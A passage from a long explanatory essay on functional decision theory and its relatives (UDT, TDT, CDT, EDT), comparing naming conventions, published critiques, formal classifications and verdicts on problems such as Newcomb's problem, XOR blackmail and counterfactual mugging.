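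The red and green buttons can provide such a case. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of 0.25 to pressing green both times, 0.65 to pressing red both times, and 0.05 to each mixed order. On the agent's second turn, surgery keeps the chance that it pressed green on the first turn at 0.3, whatever it does now. With conditioning, that chance rises to about 0.83 if it presses green and falls to about 0.07 if it presses red.

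| Method | Value of green | Value of red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on this output | $3.00 | $3.50 | Red |
| Conditioning on this output | $8.33 | $4.64 | Green |

These probabilities are invented, and neither theory includes a method for deriving them. A functional theorist could also object to the graph and argue that the two presses are one output. Under the policy forms, the agent presses green with either method, because a policy fixes both presses and the agent no longer has to estimate one from the other.

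## Is functional decision theory a family or one theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares published one rule in 2017 and said they preferred another, so "functional decision theory" referred to at least two theories from the start. Some of their colleagues use the name for a family of theories. Readers need to know which meaning a speaker intends before they can tell what FDT recommends or whether an objection refutes it.

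### How people use the name

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as one theory and describe their contribution as "a single simple decision rule". But they add in a footnote that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse the paper's equations, which could not be true if the equations defined the theory.

Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein also treat FDT as one theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and call it a generalization of earlier proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares directed, named those proposals in its announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2017), which describes FDT as a successor to TDT and a generalization of UDT. A footnote in the announcement calls FDT a "more general umbrella category" with fewer philosophical commitments than UDT.

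In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI published *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His introduction defines FDT as an umbrella term for "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory". In the conversation, Demski used the term more broadly, saying that FDT "may or may not be updateless" and that updateful FDT is "basically TDT". Bensinger replied that he didn't think FDT's creators meant the term to include TDT.

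LessWrong's reference page on TDT, which Demski expanded in February 2025, describes FDT broadly, as an attempt to write up the motivation that TDT and UDT share, and says the framework is neutral about updating. Jessica Taylor took a much narrower view in an earlier LessWrong discussion. When a reader asked for the simplest problem in which FDT and UDT give different results, she answered that they were the same thing and only the branding had changed.

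Arbital calls the wider class "logical decision theory" (LDT), which covers any theory that tells an agent to choose as if it controlled the logical output of its decision algorithm. FDT is one member, and Arbital's formula for it compares policies. Arbital treats TDT as a special way of working out what follows from an output, alongside another that uses proofs. The Alignment Forum's page *Death in Damascus* refers to "the standard updateless form of logical decision theory", which suggests that the class has other forms.

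### Why the 2017 paper didn't use the name UDT

In the exchange, Bensinger gives several reasons for the new name. "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on, and it had come to mean many things. According to MIRI, these included UDT 1.0, UDT 1.1 and several proof-based theories, which were useful as toy models but which nobody recommended following.

Bensinger had also heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world. According to that theory, only decisions matter, and it makes no sense to ask what one should expect to experience. Giving the decision theory its own name meant people could assess it separately from the anthropics. In the absent-minded driver problem, for example, someone can accept that the driver should continue with probability 2/3 and still think he should have a definite credence about which exit he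 has reached.

Soares thought this list left out the main reason, which was that Dai preferred conditioning to the paper's graph-style counterfactuals. Soares recalled that this was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

Soares said he had tried to make the formalization general enough to allow Dai's approach, and the paper does contain such a formula. Before introducing graphs, Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule with an operation called "true", which changes the agent's beliefs to represent a world where some logical sentence holds. They leave this operation undefined. Conditioning would be one way to define it, but the rest of the paper uses graph surgery.

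Bensinger conceded that the paper didn't make clear that FDT could also use conditioning. He had noticed people using "FDT" for the variants of UDT that are closest to CDT. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who took part in the conversation, had been thinking of FDT as "updateless CDT".

Bensinger says the paper calls FDT "a decision theory" because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it for mainstream philosophers, who use that phrase for CDT and EDT even though each has dozens of formulations. He suspects that people around MIRI would sort ten decision algorithms into about eight theories, where a philosopher might see two. By the philosophers' standard, FDT can be both a family and one theory, so it is more useful to ask what its members have in common.

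### What each meaning implies

Counterfactual mugging tests whether a theory updates, and Dai's numbered copies test whether it coordinates choices across observations.

| Meaning of "FDT" | Counterfactual mugging | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every theory with logical counterfactuals, including TDT | No single answer | No single answer |
| UDT and its close relatives | Pays | Depends on whether the agent compares acts or policies |
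| The rule printed in 2017 | Pays | Can fail |
| The policy form, as in Arbital's formula | Pays | Succeeds |

If FDT includes TDT, the claim that FDT pays the mugger needs qualification. MIRI's announcement is unclear on this point. It says that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", which suggests that FDT corrects the mistake. But it also lists updatelessness among the further commitments that MIRI's researchers tended to hold, as though FDT did not require it. The two statements are compatible if the listed commitment is to a stronger kind of updatelessness, such as ignoring the results of one's own calculations.

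Some people want FDT to leave open whether an agent should update. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI said in the exchange that FDT is mainly about whether an agent should identify with its algorithm or with its physical body. He treated updating, and the choice between conditioning and causal counterfactuals, as separate questions. Demski said he had sometimes thought that updatelessness was "doomed" and that agents would need some other reason to pay the mugger. He wasn't sure that realistic agents have a single prior to go back to. Someone with these doubts can still accept logical counterfactuals, but "logical decision theory" already describes that position.

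If FDT is UDT under a new name, it also has one version that chooses acts, like UDT 1.0, and another that chooses policies, like UDT 1.1. Taylor's answer then holds for the standard puzzles, but not always for problems like the red and green buttons, where surgery and conditioning can give different results.

The printed rule gives definite answers given a graph and a prior, but agents who follow it can fail to coordinate. In the LessWrong discussion where Taylor commented, another reader called the rule a downgrade from UDT because it left out Dai's 2010 correction. Soares replied that he knew of no case where the correction mattered without some kind of coordination between agents. Someone then gave him the following example.

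An agent learns the result of a calculation, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and takes act 0 or act 1. A predictor knows the agent's source code but not the result. It forecasts p, the chance of act 1 if the result is 0, and q, the chance of act 1 if the result is 1. The agent's payoff depends only on the forecasts:

p − 100(p − q)²

If the agent always takes one definite act after each result, there are four policies.

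| Act if the result is 0 | Act if the result is 1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −100 |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the result is 0, and the agent expects that it would have taken act 0 if the result had been 1. Under the printed rule, it holds that other act fixed, so it compares 0 with −99 and takes act 0. Under the policy form, it chooses the policy with the payoff of 1. Soares agreed that the footnote limiting the difference to multi-agent dilemmas was incorrect, but he still thought that policy selection mattered only when something like several instances of the agent had to coordinate before making their observations.

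### Which version the critics address

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) contains objections from his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended that a philosophy journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. In his simplest case, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

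Because the payment is so small, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer almost never targets a refuser by mistake. If so, the objection applies to both forms of FDT, both versions of UDT, and a causal theorist who chooses a policy before the blackmailer makes her prediction. An agent that uses logical counterfactuals but holds the observation fixed pays the $1, so Schwarz is objecting here to how FDT treats observations.

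Schwarz's Procreation case also needs logical counterfactuals. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. A causal policy selector treats the father's choice as fixed and stays childless. An agent that takes its own existence as given also stays childless.

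Schwarz reads FDT as one function whose recommendation changes for everybody at once. The published rule is narrower, because the agent supposes a different output only for its own inputs, which are its beliefs, graph and observation. The father's choice varies with the son's only if the father had the same inputs or the graph links their outputs in some other way. Schwarz stipulates that they faced the same choice, but a defender of FDT could deny that two people with different lives would have the same inputs.

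He also doubts that beliefs revised by an impossible supposition are still probabilities. The agent must suppose an output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic that logically rules it out, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. This objection applies to TDT's graphs too, but not to CDT with policies. UDT's conditioning faces a related difficulty, because the agent's prior has to assign probabilities below 1 to facts that follow from things the agent already knows.

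The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) also focuses on the 2017 paper, to have "a clear object of discussion". In his best-known case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right.

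MacAskill says FDT recommends taking Left. He objects that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the better one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under the prior, taking Left kills the agent in one of every 10²⁴ cases, while taking Right always costs $100. Right would therefore be the better policy only if the agent valued its life at more than $10²⁶.

One reply pointed out that the story leaves open what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left, and a real agent that sees a bomb can conclude that the predictor has erred. The simulated agent's choice then doesn't depend on what the real agent does after seeing a bomb, so UDT takes Right. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, UDT takes Left. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast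 what the agent would do if it saw the bomb.

In the same reply, the commenter raised a difficulty about selfishness. An agent looking at the bomb might be the simulation, and a selfish agent would reason that its choice matters to it only if it is the real one, so it should take Right. UDT can't represent this motive because its utility function evaluates whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter was writing about UDT but added that "presumably everything transfers to FDT". It is unclear whether this point transfers, because the printed rule assigns utilities to outcomes and leaves open whether an outcome can include such a marker.

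MacAskill's other main objection is about which processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, but different algorithms if it has its usual meaning. MacAskill sees no deeper fact that could settle the matter, so he thinks FDT's advice is indeterminate even when a predictor simulates the agent, and he calls FDT more a "promissory note" than a new decision theory.

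| Objection | FDT, both forms | Logical counterfactuals, observation held fixed | CDT, policy chosen before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses to pay the blackmailer | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| It takes the box with the bomb | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| It chooses misery in Procreation | Applies if father and son share inputs | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Nothing settles which systems run the same algorithm | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |

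TDT belongs in the middle column only if it holds the observation fixed. If it recomputes the observation, a TDT agent normally refuses the blackmailer and takes Left.

One of MacAskill's examples doesn't work against any of these versions. Suppose an agent expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and learns that it prefers hummus. MacAskill thinks a theory that judges acts by the prior would still recommend avocado. Demski replied that such a theory evaluates responses to information, and choosing hummus after learning that one prefers it has higher expected utility even under the prior. The printed rule also recommends hummus.

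Other objections would apply to any decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. As a reader replied, one can imagine a world that punishes the followers of any theory.

Demski's general response to MacAskill was that FDT was an umbrella term and that its vagueness was "partly by design". He recommended UDT as the more concrete target. When he says that UDT gets the most utility, he means that it has the highest expected utility according to its own prior. This gives a clear standard for problems with one agent and fully specified rules, but it doesn't answer the question about the calculators. If FDT is an umbrella term, a bad answer from one version doesn't refute it, but its defenders also can't claim that it outperforms CDT, because only a particular rule can do that.

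### The least confusing usage

The clearest option is to call the whole class "logical decision theory" and keep "FDT" for the 2017 theory, which uses logical counterfactuals and doesn't condition on the observation. Where acts and policies might lead to different answers, writers should also specify whether they mean the act form or the policy form. TDT, UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can keep their own names, and a rule that adds conditioning on the observation should be called "updateful FDT" rather than just "FDT".

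This is close to the meaning that Bensinger says was intended in the paper, except that he would also count versions that use conditioning. It gives FDT a single answer to counterfactual mugging, and it is the version that Schwarz and MacAskill criticized. It also lets a writer discuss what TDT and UDT share without implying that they agree about updating. The drawbacks are that "updateful FDT" becomes a slightly odd name for something outside FDT, and that Demski's writing still uses the broader meaning.

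The label "commitment theory", suggested in 2026, would be less precise. It omits the logical counterfactuals that distinguish these theories from CDT, and a causal theorist can also favor acting on the best advance commitment.

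## 2019 to 2023: classifying the theories and finding problems that separate them

Two decision theories differ in practice only if agents who follow them would act differently in some problem. Classifications from 2019 onward sort the theories by their formulas. Matching each difference with a problem takes more care, because some of the usual pairings rely on a disputed reading of TDT or on an assumption about how two agents came to be alike.

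### Three questions about a formula

A classification published on LessWrong in 2019 distinguishes decision theories by whether the agent compares acts, policies or something else, whether it conditions on what it has observed, and what kind of supposition it uses. A theory's formula usually shows the first two.

| Theory | Compares | Updates | Supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Acts | Yes | Causal |
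| EDT | Acts | Yes | Conditional probability |
| TDT | Acts | Yes | Logical |
| UDT 1.0 and FDT's act form | Acts | No | Logical |
| UDT 1.1 and FDT's policy form | Policies | No | Logical |

UDT2, a later and only loosely described idea of Dai's, seems to compare whole algorithms. Logical decision theory is the name for the entire class and leaves the first two questions open.

The same classification gives one problem for each pair of theories that should lead to different acts.

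| | UDT 1.0, FDT's act form | TDT | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UDT 1.1, FDT's policy form** | Numbered copies | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker | Newcomb's problem |
| **UDT 1.0, FDT's act form** | – | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker | Newcomb's problem |
| **TDT** | – | – | Parfit's hitchhiker | Newcomb's problem |
| **EDT** | – | – | – | Newcomb's problem |

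The entry for TDT and EDT depends on the recomputed-observation reading of TDT, in which the agent pays the driver. On the fixed-observation reading, the TDT agent refuses to pay, as an EDT agent does, so a different problem is needed to separate the two theories. One such problem is the smoking lesion, where only the EDT agent gives up smoking.

Grouping UDT 1.0 with FDT's act form is also approximate, because conditioning on an output and intervening on it can lead to different choices in the problem with the red and green buttons.

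Garrabrant split the third question into two in 2021. The first is whether an agent conditions or intervenes, and the second is whether it does so on its physical act or on the output of a computation. Together with whether the agent updates, these give eight combinations.

### Decision rules as nodes

MacDermott and colleagues reduce the eight combinations to six. They argue that the difference between an act and a computation doesn't matter to an agent that conditions, because evidence about what it does now is also evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations. The difference does matter to an agent that intervenes, and they treat it as a choice between physical and logical notions of causality. This leaves evidential, causal and functional theories, each with an updateful and an updateless version.

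The same kind of graph represents all six theories. Each ordinary node, such as the agent's decision D, has a second node for the mechanism that determines its value. The mechanism for D is the agent's decision rule R, which assigns an act to each observation. In Newcomb's problem, R influences both the decision and the predictor's forecast.

An agent that intervenes on D cuts the arrow from R, so the forecast stays the same and the agent takes both boxes. If it conditions on D instead, its act is evidence about R and therefore about the forecast, so it takes one box. If it intervenes on R, the act and the forecast both change, and it also takes one box.

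The extra node also helps show whether a problem makes sense. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor tries to forecast only whether the agent will take one box. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing will prove her wrong every time, however skilled she is. In the graph, the forecast and the decision would influence each other. This loop disappears if the predictor instead forecasts part of the agent's rule, such as what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

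With U for utility and Obs for the observation, the agent maximizes one of these six quantities:

- **EDT:** E(U | D, Obs)
- **CDT:** E(U | do(D), Obs), in a physical causal model
- **Updateful FDT:** E(U | do(D), Obs), in a logical causal model
- **Updateless EDT:** E(U | R)
- **Updateless CDT:** E(U | do(R)), in a physical causal model
- **FDT:** E(U | do(R)), in a logical causal model

MacDermott and colleagues give these verdicts for three problems.

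| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

EDT has the same row as updateful FDT, and updateless EDT has the same row as FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT and FDT disagree only on problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. They suggest substituting updateless EDT for FDT because updateless EDT needs only ordinary correlations. A researcher could in principle apply updateless CDT by assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording the results, but nobody knows of an experiment that would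 show what follows from a logical intervention.

EDT and updateless EDT can also disagree when the agent observes nothing, as in a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so an EDT agent expects to lose about $900 by taking it and takes the $1, as she predicted. An updateless EDT agent conditions on her rule instead of her action. A ray is equally likely under either rule, so she adopts the rule of taking $100.

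The scheme does not distinguish UDT 1.0 from UDT 1.1, because the agent chooses a whole rule in all the updateless formulas. None of its formulas describes an agent that does not update on its observation but still chooses a single act, so the scheme can't explain why numbered copies that follow UDT 1.0 may choose the same letter and get nothing.

A seventh formula would fill the gap:

E(U | do(R(x) = a)), in a logical causal model

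Here the agent sets only the rule's entry for its own observation x, and leaves the other entries as they were.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Updateless CDT and FDT give different verdicts only in the last column. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem in that column, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate. They know that they reason in the same way.

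| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As in Soares and Fallenstein's version with identical agents, choosing a policy doesn't help a causal reasoner, because there is nothing to observe. An agent following updateless CDT expects to get $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does, so both defect and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent compares the $1,000,000 she gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 she gets if both defect, so she cooperates.

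The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. With the physical graph, however, an agent following updateless CDT takes one box but defects against her twin, because she treats the predictor's forecast as an effect of her decision rule, but not her twin's rule. In that graph, both twins' rules are effects of the same source code, and intervening on hers doesn't change her twin's. In the logical graph, the intervention changes what the code produces wherever it runs, so she cooperates. An agent following updateless EDT cooperates whichever graph she uses, because her rule is evidence about her twin's.

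MacDermott and colleagues point out that updating makes no difference when an agent plays against a twin and each chooses once without observing anything. The problem therefore separates theories only by the kind of supposition they use.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example with a larger group of ten agents. Each can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. CDT agents who know that the others also follow CDT vote only if they already expect the other nine to vote. FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote.

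### XOR blackmail

Causal and functional theories agree about the next problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapted from the story of the researcher who asks for $100 million during a rumored scandal. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter explaining the arrangement if exactly one of these statements is true:

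- The house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 when she receives the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay when she receives the letter.

"XOR" is the logical operator for "exactly one of these". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because it normally means something else. The predictor did not bring in the termites and does not threaten to do anything if she refuses.

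Yudkowsky and Soares leave the probability of termites open. If it is 1%, the two policies have these results.

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Her policy affects whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites. If the probability of termites is p, a policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, so refusing is better unless p is 1. FDT agents therefore refuse, as do agents following either version of UDT.

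An EDT agent pays, as in the scandal story. Once she has the letter, she compares a loss of $1,000 if she pays with a loss of $1,000,000 if she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that self-knowledge doesn't help her. Even if she is already sure she will pay, the letter is still good news.

A CDT agent refuses because paying can't remove termites. But she and an FDT agent disagree about what would have happened had they paid. Suppose each has termites and has received the letter. The CDT agent says she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. The FDT agent says the predictor would not have written to her.

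As in counterfactual mugging, whether payers or refusers do better depends on who is counted. With 10,000 homeowners of each type and termites in exactly 1% of each group's houses, the predictor writes to 9,900 payers, who lose $1,000 each, and to 100 refusers, who lose $1,000,000 each. Among those who receive the letter, payers do much better than refusers. But among all homeowners, the payers lose $9.9 million more in total, all of which goes to the predictor.

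#### What an updateful FDT agent does with the letter

MacDermott and colleagues write that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about XOR blackmail. Since an EDT agent pays, this implies that an updateful FDT agent refuses. But under their formula, she seems to pay if one conditions in the usual way. She first supposes that her algorithm returns "pay", then considers only cases in which she receives the letter. Her house has no termites in any of those cases, so she pays for the same reason as an EDT agent.

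The answer changes if she updates before supposing an output. Let t be her probability of termites after reading the letter but before deciding what to do.

| What the agent does | Loss if she pays | Loss if she refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposes an output, then conditions on the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Updates on the letter, then holds both t and the letter fixed | t × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | t × $1,000,000 | Refuse |
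| Updates on the letter, then recomputes whether she would have received it | t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 | t × $1,000,000 | Refuse, or a tie if t = 1 |

The first and third methods are the fixed-observation and recomputed-observation readings of TDT. With transparent boxes, the agent takes both under the first method and one under the third. Only the second method gives both of MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts, which are to take both boxes and to refuse to pay for the letter. Its drawback, which CDT shares, is that the agent considers cases in which she has no termites, refuses to pay and still receives the letter, although an honest, infallible predictor would never have sent it.

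XOR blackmail therefore separates FDT from updateful FDT only if the agent supposes an output first and then conditions. The formula ordinarily means this, so the verdict that updateful FDT pays is better supported, but it conflicts with what MacDermott and colleagues imply.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a betting problem from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that makes the drawback of the first method clearer. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they lose, while a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they lose. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win the bet.

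If she hears that she will win, betting on the Red Sox gains $2, compared with $1 for the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1, compared with $2 for the Yankees. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series, while someone who always bets on the Yankees expects to gain $7. An updateful FDT agent that uses the first method makes the same mistake as the EDT agent, because it also treats the announcement as settled.

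Among bettors who receive the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always do better than those who back the Yankees. Red Sox backers still do worse overall, because they hear bad news in nine games out of ten, while Yankees backers hear it in only one. An agent that compares policies before the announcement takes this difference in frequency into account.

### Policy-based theories from philosophy

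Meacham's paper contains an updateless theory of its own. The preprint dates from May 2009, three months before Dai proposed UDT. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if an agent able to bind herself in advance would have avoided it. Meacham replied that such an agent faces a different problem with more options, so her success doesn't excuse a theory that fails when those options are missing.

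One of their examples involves no prediction. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on, and each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. If she treats her other choices as independent of the present one, accepting a piece always looks better, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

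Meacham's rule has her compare "comprehensive strategies", which assign an act to every decision problem she could face. A decision problem here consists of her current beliefs, her current utilities and the acts available. The value of a strategy CS is:

Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

Here the wᵢ are the possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon stands for either a causal or an evidential supposition. Eve can now choose to take only the first n pieces, which is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. No strategy is best, because a larger n is always slightly better, so Meacham allows her to settle for one that is good enough.

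This rule is policy-based and updateless, like UDT 1.1, but does not use logical counterfactuals. Its two versions correspond to updateless CDT and updateless EDT. Meacham called the theory "committal" in the preprint, and later writers call it cohesive decision theory. He also gives a variant for agents that have changed their goals or are unsure what they first believed. The variant uses their current utilities and averages over the initial credences they might have had.

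Choosing a complete strategy has a drawback, because the agent evaluates each strategy as if she will follow it. Meacham notes that under his theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, even if she believes she will probably drink once she is there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a theory called policy-based causal decision theory that avoids one form of this problem. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She would get a $100 discount if she registered last year, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is her probability that she registered, joining is worth:

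p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50

She should therefore join only if p is at least 1/2. The best complete plan was to register and then join. If she carried out the rest of this plan, she would join even when p was 10%, for an expected loss of $40. Barnett's agent decides only about the present problem, so she remains uncertain about last year.

In Barnett's formula, the agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

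Σₒ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_{D,a})) × U(o)

where Cr is the agent's credence, o is an outcome, and π_{D,a} means "be the kind of agent that takes act a in decision problem D". Two policies count as the same if they prescribe the same act in D. Barnett also includes the agent's observations in the description of D, so a copy that has seen the number 1 faces a different problem from one that has seen the number 2. Despite its name, the theory is therefore act-based in the sense used here. It resembles a causal version of UDT 1.0, and it has the same difficulty with the numbered copies.

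Barnett's agent ignores what has happened since her policy came into existence, so she pays in counterfactual mugging. Barnett admits having no compelling argument for paying in that case, but defends the general rule because it also leads the agent to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

#### When a policy comes into existence

A causal theory's recommendations depend on what kind of physical thing a policy is and when it first exists. Barnett takes a policy to be the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, such as the agent's original source code. On this view, the recommendation in the twin prisoner's dilemma depends on how the twins came about.

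- **Shared algorithm:** a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents. Intervening on it changes both, so they cooperate.
- **Independent designs:** the professor asks the students to use their favorite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. Each design is a separate policy, so each agent holds the other's choice fixed and defects.

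An FDT agent cooperates in both cases, because both agents run the same computation. MacDermott and colleagues' conclusion that an updateless CDT agent defects can therefore be relied on only if the agents were designed independently.

Barnett uses the same idea to dispute Soares and Fallenstein's account of retro blackmail, in which a researcher has a copy of the agent's original code. They held that a causal agent can't influence the researcher's model of that code, even if it chooses a policy. Barnett answers that the original code is the policy and influences both the agent and the copy, so the agent binds itself to refuse.

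Causal control over the past is still limited. Meacham considers a Newcomb predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born. Even a causal theorist who can commit herself in advance takes both boxes, because nothing she does can affect the forecast. An agent following Barnett's theory should do the same if the forecast came before anything that implements her policy. An FDT agent takes one box as long as the predictor modeled the same computation.

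The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 causal theory is harder to classify. He argues that the agent's decision situation is a common cause of the act and the prediction, so a causal theorist should take one box. Barnett suspects that this theory is equivalent to policy-based causal decision theory, while MacDermott and colleagues compare it with updateful FDT. The two comparisons differ on whether an agent following Spohn's theory updates, and Barnett finds Spohn's paper unclear on problems that would settle this.

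### Verdicts and tests

The table below combines these verdicts with those for the earlier problems. An asterisk marks a verdict that is disputed or that depends on how one fills in the theory's missing details. Updateless CDT and updateless EDT here choose whole rules, as in MacDermott and colleagues' scheme.

| Version | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Transparent boxes, million visible | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail | Numbered copies |
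|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both | Defects | Both | Refuses | Refuses | Can fail |
| EDT | One | Cooperates | Both | Refuses | Pays | Can fail |
| Updateless CDT | One* | Defects* | One* | Pays* | Refuses | Succeeds* |
| Updateless EDT | One | Cooperates | One | Pays | Refuses | Succeeds |
| TDT | One | Cooperates | One* | Refuses* | Refuses* | Can fail* |
| Updateful FDT | One | Cooperates | Both | Refuses | Pays* | Can fail |
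| UDT 1.0, FDT's act form | One | Cooperates | One | Pays | Refuses | Can fail |
| UDT 1.1, FDT's policy form | One | Cooperates | One | Pays | Refuses | Succeeds |

The asterisks for updateless CDT mark verdicts that depend on whether the policy causes the prediction or the other agent's behavior. The TDT verdicts on the transparent boxes and XOR blackmail assume that the agent recomputes its observation. TDT's refusal in the counterfactual mugging assumes that its graph isn't drawn so that the agent still cares about what happens if the coin lands the other way. Dai only suspected that TDT could fail with the numbered copies. The table leaves out the absent-minded driver because several of these theories give no answer without an added rule for the driver's beliefs about where he is.

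Four tests narrow down which version an unknown agent follows, assuming that it accepts each story as told and makes no mistakes.

1. **Twin prisoner's dilemma, with two independently written programs.** An agent that defects uses causal supposition, so it doesn't belong to the family. If it cooperates, continue with the second test.
2. **Counterfactual mugging.** An agent that pays does not update on the coin, so go to the fourth test. If it refuses, go to the third. The story has to rule out that the agent is itself a simulation, since that could lead an updateful agent to pay.
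3. **Transparent boxes, with the million visible.** An agent that takes one box recomputes its observation, as Yudkowsky described for TDT in 2009. One that takes both follows EDT or updateful FDT. The smoking lesion separates these two if one accepts it as a fair problem, and XOR blackmail can then show how an updateful FDT agent uses its observation.
4. **Numbered copies, repeated with different labels.** An agent that ever fails is comparing acts, as under UDT 1.0 or FDT's act form. Success in a single round proves little, because an agent that compares acts can also succeed if its prior happens to favor a different letter for each copy.

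An agent that pays the mugger and succeeds with every set of labels could be following UDT 1.1, FDT's policy form or updateless EDT. The smoking lesion might rule out updateless EDT, but none of these problems separates UDT 1.1 from FDT's policy form.

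## 2017 to 2026: what an updateless agent should ignore

So far, updating has meant conditioning on an observation, such as the sight of a full box or Omega's report of a coin toss. But an agent can also learn without observing anything new, for example by calculating the thousandth digit of π. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) treats thinking longer as a kind of updating. "Do not update" might therefore mean that an agent should ignore only its observations, or that it should ignore some of its calculations as well.

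### Mugging with a digit of π

The difference shows up when a digit of π replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging. Omega tells the agent that the trillionth digit of π is odd and asks for $100. If the digit had been even, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay on hearing "odd".

An agent following UDT 1.1 sets aside what Omega told it and compares policies. But comparing policies is itself a calculation, and an agent with enough time may compute the digit along the way. Let e be its probability that the digit is even when it chooses. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth:

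e × $10,000 − (1 − e) × $100 = $10,100e − $100

| What the agent has worked out | e | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| The digit is 98% likely to be odd | 0.02 | $102 |
| The digit is odd | 0 | −$100 |

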